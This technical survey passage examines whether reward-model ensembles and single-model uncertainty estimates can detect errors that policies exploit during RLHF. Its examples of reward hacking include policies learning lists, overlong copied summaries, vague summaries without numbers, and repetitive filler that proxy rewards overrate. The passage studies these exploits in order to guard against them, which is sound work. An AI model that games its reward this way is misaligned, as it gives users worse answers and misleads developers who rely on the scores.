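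Best-of-N uses a known number of draws. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that every response it returns comes from the reference policy, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often that policy produces the exploit and on the number of draws. In reinforcement learning, the probabilities themselves change. Once a training run has sampled a defective response and rewarded it, the next update makes that response more likely, so a defect that began at one in a million can become more common.

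## Does disagreement among reward models reveal their errors?

If several reward models give the same response very different scores, at least some of those scores must be wrong. But models that agree may all be right or all be wrong in the same way. The more errors the models share, the less useful their disagreement is as a warning.

### How an ensemble produces an error estimate

An ensemble is a group of models that each predict the same quantity separately. Its members must differ, and the easiest way to make them differ is to change the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten scores for one short answer about who created Superman still varied widely.

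Some of the disagreement among reward models may not be error, because each model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to $(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Without a step like this, the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, practitioners often overlook this step and get inflated spreads as a result.

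The same paper lists other ways to make members differ. A developer can give each member a random resample of the preference data (a bootstrap), or train a separate low-rank adapter for each, which is a small set of extra weights added to a common language model. Freezing the language model and training only several small output networks, called heads, on top of it takes even less compute. Dropout uses one network, which the developer runs several times with different parts switched off at random. The option that takes the most compute is to start each member from a separately pretrained language model.

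Whatever the construction, the usual estimate takes the mean of the $J$ scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} r_j, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) instead measures disagreement by the largest gap between any two members' scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which trains many heads on a frozen language model, multiplies the standard deviation by a constant to get upper and lower bounds on the reward. Developers can then optimize against the lower bound or the lowest member's score, as Coste and colleagues did, or send the responses that members disagree on to annotators and retrain on the new labels.

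### Shared error and visible error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what the spread of reward models' scores measures. Once all the models are on one scale and their offsets are removed, model $j$'s score is $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is the true reward and $e_j$ is the error. Suppose every error has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$.

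The variance of the average error $\bar e$ is a sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Now define the disagreement $D$ as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The true reward cancels out of those distances, so $D$ depends only on the errors. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the average squared distance from it. Taking expectations gives $s^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) + \mathbb{E}[D]$, and therefore

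$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

A model's error variance divides exactly into a part that remains after averaging and a part that appears as disagreement between models. When $\rho$ is high, the ensemble has a large error but little disagreement.

It helps to express the first formula as an effective number of members, $J_{\text{eff}} = J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$, which is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate. For five models with $s = 1$:

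| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Effective members | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

Afrin and Shihab fitted a correlation of about 0.65 to a pair of real reward models. At that correlation, averaging five models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.4 independent ones, and averaging infinitely many would be equivalent to averaging only $1/0.65$, or about 1.5. The usual formula would give a spread of about 0.6 for the five models, while the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.85. Dividing the spread by $\sqrt 5$, as for the average of five independent measurements, would give about 0.26, less than a third of the correct figure.

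These are averages over many responses, but a developer mostly wants to know which responses have the largest errors. If the errors are normally distributed, with the same variance and correlation for every response, then $D$ and $\bar e$ are statistically independent, so the responses with the most disagreement are no more likely to have a large average error than the rest. Disagreement can rank errors only if some responses are harder to score than others and that difficulty increases both the shared error and the disagreement. This is plausible for unfamiliar responses, but not guaranteed.

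Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would rank errors only loosely, because a large variance makes a large error more likely but not certain. *POETS* (2026) proves that if errors are normally distributed and the ensemble predicts their variance exactly for every response, the correlation between predicted variance and squared error is at most 0.577.

### What optimization does to the two parts

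Each error splits further into a shared component $c$ and an individual component $u_j$. With $s = 1$ and $\rho = 0.65$, their variances are 0.65 and 0.35. Averaging five models leaves the shared variance at 0.65 and reduces the individual variance to $0.35/5 = 0.07$.

Suppose best-of-N selects on the ensemble mean and the errors are normal. The winner's overstatement divides in proportion to these variances, so 90% of it ($0.65/0.72$) is shared error. Disagreement about the winner still averages 0.28, the same as for a random response. A policy can therefore exploit the mean heavily without increasing the ensemble's disagreement.

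Disagreement is more informative if the policy is optimized against one ensemble member and the others are used only for comparison. The overestimate in the winning response's score is then 65% shared among the members and 35% specific to the one being optimized against. The other models' scores will still include the shared part, but not the specific part.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how large the overstatement can get. They assume that the error of the mean is sub-Gaussian with parameter $v$, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For $K$ candidate responses with errors $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and any $\lambda > 0$,

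$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k} \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, so its expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Its true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ in expectation.

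For 64 draws, the overstatement bound is 2.9 with a single model ($v = 1$) and 2.4 with the five-model ensemble ($v = 0.72$). The ensemble's bound reaches 2.9 at about 320 draws, which is $64^{1.39}$, where the exponent is the effective number of members. With five independent models, reaching 2.9 would take $64^5$ draws, about a billion.

The bounds are loose. In simulations with normal errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the shortfall never exceeded 12% of its own. The bounds also assume light-tailed errors, which the previous section showed can't be taken for granted. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that adapt to earlier scores, provided the errors remain centered and light-tailed given the search's full history. They point out that repeated policy training can break this condition, because it moves the policy towards responses where the scores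 are no longer calibrated.

### Why the scores alone cannot expose a shared error

Suppose five reward models all give one extra point to answers formatted as lists. The models are right if readers value the formatting that much, but they share a bias if readers don't care about it. The scores, and any statistic a developer could calculate from them, are the same in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof of this. Let $h(x,y)$ be any function that averages zero over the candidate responses, and replace the true reward $q$ by $q + h$ and every error $e_j$ by $e_j - h$. Each score $q + e_j$ stays the same, and so does the disagreement, but the average error changes by $-h$. Since $h$ was arbitrary, the scores put no limit on the common-mode error, which is the error that all members share on a response.

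The result holds regardless of the number of models, their size or the shape of the error distribution. Avoiding this limit requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. For example, the aggregation method CARE assumes a particular structure of hidden confounders and recovers the shared part of the errors under that assumption. The limit matters more in practice when the shared error is larger.

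### Does the spread rank errors on a fixed test set?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test on language models. They started every ensemble member from the same pretrained model, a small relative of DeepMind's Gopher with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member got a new random output layer and its own bootstrap sample, which gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. They fine-tuned all of each member's parameters on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

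The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated. To test whether disagreement among its members indicated errors, the researchers needed to know the true probabilities, so they trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated it as an oracle. They drew new labels from the oracle's predictions and trained ensembles on a subset of the relabeled data. For every test pair, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence from the oracle.

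The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. The researchers calculated that the spread explained about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble was well calibrated but ranked its errors poorly. Even a perfect ensemble would not have scored near 1, but 0.36 can't be read as a fraction of the 57.7% ceiling from *POETS*, which applies to a different kind of correlation.

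Gleave and Irving suggested that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough, but size alone seems unlikely to help that much. For normally distributed scores, the variance estimated from three members has a relative error of about 100%, which falls to 22% with 42 members. A less noisy estimate could account for the improvement they saw, and little of that noise is left for a larger ensemble to remove.

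Their other experiment tested active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. The algorithm repeatedly looked at 16 random comparisons from a large pool and requested the human label for the one expected to be most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison with the highest variance between members, another picked a member at random and followed its preferences, and a third chose the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. Over five training runs, none did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

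The third version probably failed because it favored pairs that people disagree about, and labels for such pairs carry little information. The researchers attributed the ensemble methods' poor results to weak uncertainty estimates, which they thought arose because all the members came from the same pretrained model. They also noted that summarization is a narrow task, where random selection may be hard to beat. Other researchers had earlier tried a similar ensemble method on robotics and Atari tasks, and it improved learning in about three quarters of them.

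Later results on active learning are mixed. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), choosing queries with a deep ensemble beat choosing them at random, with high statistical significance, while dropout gave no benefit. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studied reward models that score each step of a solution and found that the spread between heads and a model's own uncertainty complement each other. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab used DPO to train policies on the prompts where their reward models disagreed most, and compared them with policies trained on random prompts. The average difference over three training seeds was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot can't distinguish a useful gain from none.

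Labeling the examples that reward models disagree on can improve the models even if their disagreement gives no information about the errors they share, because the labels at least reduce the errors specific to each model. Success in active learning is therefore weak evidence that disagreement would reveal when a policy is exploiting the ensemble.

### Different seeds under real optimization

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models make the same errors because they share a pretrained model. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful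 assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors.

The 25 largest reward models for Reddit summaries had similar accuracy on held-out preference pairs, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but their scores differed under optimization. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points above a random summary, on average. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored those same choices 1.96 points above a random summary, and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 points above.

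Using independently pretrained models thus removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement, while using models that differed only in fine-tuning removed about a ninth. Most fine-tuning ensembles therefore miss errors that a change of pretraining seed would reveal. The remaining 1.68 points could be real quality or an error common to all 25 models, and comparing the models with one another can't show which.

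The researchers next optimized against ensembles of five reward models, using a larger T5 reward model as the gold reward. In best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the output beat the reference policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models from different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with five from different pretraining seeds. The choice between the mean, the median and more cautious ways of combining the scores made little difference.

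Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further and produced clear overoptimization. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the gold reward from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model. The gold reward fell from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the mean of five with different pretraining seeds. With the two larger model sizes, it did not fall for pretraining ensembles.

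That last result may be overstated because the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and could share their errors. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on this data, as the judge, they found more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the reference policy.

### Exploits that every member rewards

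Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific behaviors the policies had learned. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% when the policy was trained against any one of three of the five ensemble members, and also when it was trained against the full ensemble.

Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the summaries they preferred were far shorter than the policy's. For news, where the reward measured only factual consistency, the policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague sentence is hard to contradict. The ensembles helped little on that task, and it hardly mattered which kind of seed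 varied.

In every case, the members rewarded the same habit, so averaging them couldn't remove it. The researchers attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, where the training data constrains them only loosely. Far from the training data, where optimization moves the policy, they can all extrapolate in the same direction and agree with great confidence.

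Varying the seeds also leaves the preference data unchanged. If annotators slightly favored longer summaries, every member learns to favor them too, however it was pretrained. Bootstrapping doesn't help much with such a bias, because a random half of a biased dataset has about the same bias as the whole. Gleave and Irving measured a slightly higher rank correlation with bootstrapping than without it, but the difference was not significant.

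### Cheaper ensembles have more in common

Few developers would pretrain five language models to compute one reward. The usual ways to save compute all make the ensemble members share more. They share the most when they are heads on one frozen model, because no head can use a feature that the model lacks.

*RewardUQ* compared heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian output layer, using language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen improved greatly when that model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on 26 million preference pairs, but all the heads then inherit that reward model's biases. The comparison used a fixed benchmark of preference pairs and didn't optimize a policy, so we can't tell from it whether the better scores came with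 a larger shared error.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, reduce computation further. They copy parts of one model into eight "experts", train them together on preference data, and then merge them into a single network. In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions with more active experts generally reached a higher gold reward than ensembles of four separately trained models, though gold reward still declined after its peak. The merged network returns one score without a spread, so the advantage came from a better score rather than an uncertainty estimate. Here too, the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models being tested.

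### How many judges a panel is worth

Reward models built on different companies' base models might seem more independent than ones that differ only in their seed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured independence among nine language-model judges from seven developers. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, labeled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The task was to decide how two statements relate or which hypothesis explains an observation. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

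On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for effective members, the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding similar judges could not raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

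Differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, although some correlation is expected because hard items are hard for every judge. Even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. Judges from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44, against 0.39 for judges from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. A panel with the best judge from each developer had only 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighted voting closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap, apart from one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than plain voting on another.

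Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. This task is closer to using the judges as a source of reward. The panel was worth 2.0 votes. It chose the better response in 92.7% of pairs, and the best single judge did so in 95.5%. These results come from fixed test items, not responses optimized against the panel.

### Measuring the shared error from outside

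An outside measure of quality, or anchor, can reveal the error that reward models share, but noise in the anchor distorts the estimate. Suppose a developer uses a stronger judge's score $q + \eta$ in place of the true reward, where $\eta$ has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the reward models' errors. Each model's apparent error is then $e_j - \eta$. Because $\eta$ is the same for every model, it looks like a shared error. It adds $\tau^2$ to the apparent variance of $\bar e$ and leaves the disagreement among the models unchanged.

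Afrin and Shihab tested four reward models from three model families against a single held-out reward model and found an effective ensemble size of about 1.5. Independent noise in the held-out model would make this estimate too low. Biases that model shares with the ensemble would make it too high, because a shared mistake cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

They propose a correction that uses two anchors with independent errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Multiplying the two apparent errors and averaging gives

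$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e),$$

since all the other terms average to zero. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and anchor noise of variance 1, a single anchor gave an estimate of 1.63 and the pair gave 0.62.

Independent anchors are hard to find, however. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly toward opposite rankings. Afrin and Shihab think the correction is most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a learned judge.

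They could do this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, and five reward models scored them. The researchers tried every subset of the reward models and six ways of combining or choosing among their scores, and kept 120 problems for the final test.

Averaging the five reward models' scores reduced score inflation. On a scale where a right answer is worth 1, the averaged score overstated the selected answer's quality by 0.107 less than the average single model did (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Selecting by the averaged score also picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often (interval 0.3 to 5.8).

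No other rule reliably beat the plain mean at picking right answers. With all five models, the mean picked a right answer on 12 of the 120 test problems. Taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement and weighting the models by their error covariance each did so on 13, CARE on 11, and the single model that had looked best beforehand on 9. At least one of the 32 answers was right on 44 of the problems, so every rule picked a wrong answer on most of the problems where a right one was available. Only 3% of the generator's answers were right, and a stronger generator might show clearer differences between the rules.

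Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a certificate, an upper limit on the selected answer's error that holds with a stated probability. The certificate uses pairs of answers to the same problem, which removes the prompt's offset, and adds an allowance for sampling error to the estimated variance. With 80 pairs, the median estimate was 0.017 and the allowance was 0.61. The resulting limits were valid but uninformative, because in all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and number of draws, the limit was the largest error that the scale permits.

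Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, each from a different problem. The certificate also applies only to answers drawn from the same distribution as those pairs, so a developer who retrained the policy would have to collect new pairs.

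## Can one reward model estimate its own uncertainty?

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, and comparing them doesn't reveal the errors they share. Researchers have also tried to get an error estimate from a single model. Some estimate epistemic uncertainty by putting a probability distribution over the model's weights and measuring how much the score varies across weights that fit the training data about equally well. Others train the model to output a distribution over rewards instead of one number, which mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement between annotators.

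### Uncertainty about the last layer

A reward model's last layer multiplies a feature vector $f$, which the rest of the network computes from the prompt and response, by a weight vector $\theta$, so the reward is $\theta^\top f$. A Bayesian last layer starts from the assumption that each weight is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The training data then narrow this distribution. In the form that *RewardUQ* tested, the variance of the reward is

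$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = f^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i f_i f_i^\top\Big)^{-1} f.$$

The training loss depends only on score differences, so each $f_i$ is the preferred response's feature vector minus the rejected one's.

Suppose there are two features, length and humor, and $\lambda = 1$. In 100 training pairs the responses differ only by one unit of length, and in one pair they differ only by one unit of humor. The matrix in brackets is then diagonal, with entries 101 and 2. The reward difference between a baseline and a response one unit longer has variance $1/101$, or about 0.01. For a response one unit funnier, the variance is 0.5. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.71, so the value of humor is far less certain than the value of length.

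The formula simplifies the exact calculation for the Bradley-Terry model, which weights each pair by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that one response wins. This weight never exceeds 0.25. Omitting it lets developers avoid recomputing the whole sum whenever the model changes, but makes the estimate overconfident. Even with the largest possible weight, the variance for length would be $1/26$, which about doubles the standard deviation.

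The estimate also depends on whether $f$ describes one response or the difference between two. A third feature that records the prompt's topic would cancel out of every training pair, so its weight would keep the prior variance of 1. If a developer applies the formula to single responses, as *RewardUQ* does, one unit of this feature adds 1 to the variance of each response above. Their standard deviations become 1.00 and 1.22, and most of the contrast between them disappears, although the topic doesn't affect which response is better.

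The calculation adds little computation because it starts from an already trained reward model. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied it to an output layer of about 512 parameters and used the uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label.

### Uncertainty about the adapters

A last-layer variance treats the features as fixed and correct. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extended the idea to weights throughout the network. They trained a reward model with low-rank adapters (LoRA) in several layers, then used a Laplace approximation, which approximates the unknown distribution over the adapter weights with a normal distribution centered on the trained values $\hat\theta$.

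The covariance $\Sigma$ of that normal distribution comes from the curvature of the log posterior at $\hat\theta$. Where a small change in the weights makes the model fit the data much worse, the curvature is high and the variance is low. To turn uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about a reward, the researchers treated the reward as a linear function of the weights near $\hat\theta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights, the reward has its usual score as its mean and

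$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = g^\top \Sigma\, g.$$

For a last layer, the gradient is $f$, so we recover the earlier formula. The variance is large when a response's score depends on weights that the training data constrain only weakly.

Yang and colleagues tested this with best-of-N. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, enough to reach a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the usual formula. For each prompt, they selected the response with the highest score after subtracting a multiple of either the score's standard deviation or its variance.

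With the ordinary score, gold reward began to fall at large $N$. Both penalties improved it considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. The penalties on the selected responses grew with $N$, as expected if heavier selection finds less familiar responses. An ordinary ensemble did much better than the single model, and combining it with the Laplace variances helped further. The combined variance is probably too small, because it assumes that the members' errors are independent. The paper's conclusion also mentions a benefit in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-N.

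This was a favorable test for epistemic uncertainty because the gold model had labeled the proxy's training data. The proxy's errors therefore came from limited data and a small network, not from annotator bias.

### Outputting a distribution of rewards

If a dataset contains ratings on a scale, the simplest distribution to predict is a normal one. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model an output layer that returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. For a rating $R$, the training loss is, up to a constant,

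$$\log \sigma + \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalizes a large $\sigma$, and the second penalizes a small $\sigma$ when the prediction is wrong. Suppose annotators rate a certain type of response 2 half the time and 4 the other half. The loss is then lowest at $\mu = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, where $\sigma$ measures the annotators' disagreement. A thousand more ratings with the same split would leave both values unchanged. On responses unlike any in the training data, however, the loss doesn't determine $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ is as much an extrapolation as $\mu$. Lou and colleagues therefore measured epistemic uncertainty separately, using the gap between three such models.

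Quantile regression does not assume a normal distribution. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high, so the average loss is smallest when a tenth of the ratings lie above the prediction. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) fitted 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes on top of a frozen language model and described the result as aleatoric uncertainty.

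Dorka then combined the attributes by averaging their quantiles, with weights that depend on the prompt. This can hide a conflict between attributes. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal, every combined quantile is 0.5, which looks like complete certainty about a mediocre response.

Both methods need ratings, but most reward models learn from preference pairs. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, also predict a mean and standard deviation for each response, but they average the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions:

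$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z)$ is the logistic function, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are standard deviations. Training widens the distributions when the model ranks a pair wrongly, because this raises the probability of the observed label, and narrows them when the ranking is right.

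A single preference pair provides little information about the spread of the reward distributions. A reward gap of 1 with no uncertainty predicts a 73% preference, and so does a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of about 2.8. The model can distinguish these cases only by combining many pairs, and even then the result depends on the assumed shape of the distributions.

Sun and colleagues measure a response's uncertainty by the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than directly by its standard deviation. This is awkward under optimization because an exploit that scores far above everything else looks unusually certain. If two distributions both have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1 when the means are equal and only 0.14 when the means are four points apart. A very wide distribution can also look certain.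 If its standard deviation is ten times that of the other responses and the means are equal, the overlap is 0.44.

A variant by Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, puts a Beta distribution over the preference probability itself. The model reads $N$ example comparisons along with the response and returns a utility and a confidence. For a pair of responses, the difference in utilities sets the mean of the Beta distribution, and the two confidences set its concentration $\tau$, which behaves like a number of observations. Hong and colleagues proved that, with a uniform prior, the loss for a pair is lowest at

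$$\tau^\star = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of a penalty that keeps the distribution close to the prior. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and eight examples, $\tau^\star$ is 82 for every pair, whatever the responses contain. The same algebra gives 82 even if annotators are split on the pair. A perfectly trained model would thus have the same confidence everywhere, so any differences that a developer sees come from training that stopped short of this optimum. The theorem does stop the predicted preferences from reaching 100% on the training data, which Hong and colleagues describe as preventing overoptimization of the reward model, but it puts no limit on errors for new responses.

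### An exploit can lie along a familiar feature

In the example with length and humor, suppose the 100 pairs gave length a weight of 1 because readers preferred the longer response at the lengths they saw. A policy then writes a response ten units longer than the baseline. The predicted gain is 10, with a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 1. If readers stop valuing extra length after two units, the true gain is 2, and the prediction is wrong by about eight standard deviations.

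The variance measures uncertainty about the weight on length, but it assumes that reward rises linearly with length, so it leaves out the possibility that this assumption is wrong. The model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights gives the true reward. Adding more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 10,000 pairs, the standard deviation for the long response would fall to 0.1, but the error would still be 8.

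The formula also contains no labels. If hurried annotators chose the longer response without reading either, 100 of their comparisons would reduce the variance exactly as much as 100 careful ones. The exact Bradley-Terry weights do depend on the labels, but only through the model's predicted probabilities.

Subtracting a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation doesn't necessarily help either. Both the predicted gain and its standard deviation grow in proportion to length, so the penalized score keeps rising unless $k$ exceeds about 10. A penalty on the variance grows with the square of length and eventually exceeds the predicted gain, but with $k = 1$ the penalized score peaks at about 50 units. If humor also has a weight of 1, a standard-deviation penalty with $k = 1$ cuts the gain from one unit of humor to 0.29, but the gain from one unit of length only to 0.90. The penalty therefore pushes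 the policy away from humor, the rare feature, and toward length, the well-covered one, even if readers want humor.

The lists and overlong summaries that policies learned in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble experiments may be exploits of this kind, since annotators had seen many responses that varied in length and format. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives another, hypothetical example. A prompt asks for a brief tip, and a concise answer scores 8 while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, then pushes the policy toward the long answer and slightly away from the concise one. The paper's method predicts quantiles and uses the width of a conformally calibrated interval as the uncertainty. It would prevent this problem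 by giving the long answer a wide interval and therefore almost no influence.

That works only if the interval is wide. Pan and colleagues call the long answer atypical and hard to judge, but verbosity and bold text are common in preference data. If the raters of the training data consistently favored them, a quantile head would predict a high reward and a narrow interval.

### Unfamiliar responses can get familiar features

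If the network gives two responses the same feature vector $f$, they have the same reward and the same last-layer variance, however different they look to a reader. Researchers call this loss of differences between responses feature collapse. Preference training could plausibly cause it, because the training objective favors features that separate preferred from rejected responses in the training pairs and does nothing to preserve other features.

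Yang and colleagues give an example of text that might expose this problem. After heavy reinforcement learning against a proxy reward, a policy that had to name a company that gives back to its community wrote about integrity and compliance, then repeated "quality and ensure quality" in one form or another to the end. The proxy reward was 7.1 and the gold reward −0.9. A network that recorded the businesslike vocabulary but not the repetition would place this text among ordinary business prose. In the two-feature example its variance would be about 0.01, although no training response resembled it. (The paper doesn't establish that this is why the proxy gave such a high score.)

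A head that predicts a standard deviation or quantiles has the same weakness, since it uses the same features. Laplace-LoRA is somewhat less affected because its gradients also depend on activations in earlier layers, so two responses with identical final features can still have different variances. But the gradients can't reflect a difference between responses that the earlier layers have already lost.

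The earlier reward-model training that helped last-layer methods in *RewardUQ* might worsen this problem by removing more of the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar response.

### Early tests of reward distributions

Lou and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty estimates increase on unfamiliar material, using arithmetic as a stand-in. The predicted variances and the gaps between models were both larger on arithmetic than on ordinary responses. On 2,000 held-out prompts, the reward model was also more accurate when they discarded high-uncertainty comparisons. Both tests used fixed data, and arithmetic is easier to recognize as unfamiliar than fluent text that a policy has learned to write for a high score.

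They also optimized policies, with GPT-4 as the judge. In repeated rounds of DPO, the policy got worse when they trained it on all the pairs their reward model had labeled. When they kept only the half with the lowest uncertainty, the policy beat one trained with a better-matched reward model. In PPO without an uncertainty penalty, the policy won 60.2% of comparisons against its starting point. Penalizing responses whose uncertainty was above a threshold raised the win rate at all three thresholds they tried, and the loosest worked best. So the estimates helped, at least with this reward model and policy. But these are final win rates, which don't show whether quality would fall with more optimization.

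Dorka's quantile model scored 91.2 on RewardBench for the accuracy of its average prediction, slightly above a similar model that predicted single values (90.8). Dorka also trained two policies, one on the expected reward and one on a utility that gives extra weight to low quantiles. The second policy's low quantiles were higher, and its expected reward was similar. But Dorka used the same quantile model to train and evaluate the policies. Optimization would raise those quantiles even if they were wrong, so the experiment gives no evidence about true reward.

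### Results from 2025 and 2026

Sun and colleagues ran two fixed tests of their overlap measure. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the average uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell, as aleatoric uncertainty should. Average uncertainty was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat. An ensemble of five reward models showed neither pattern clearly.

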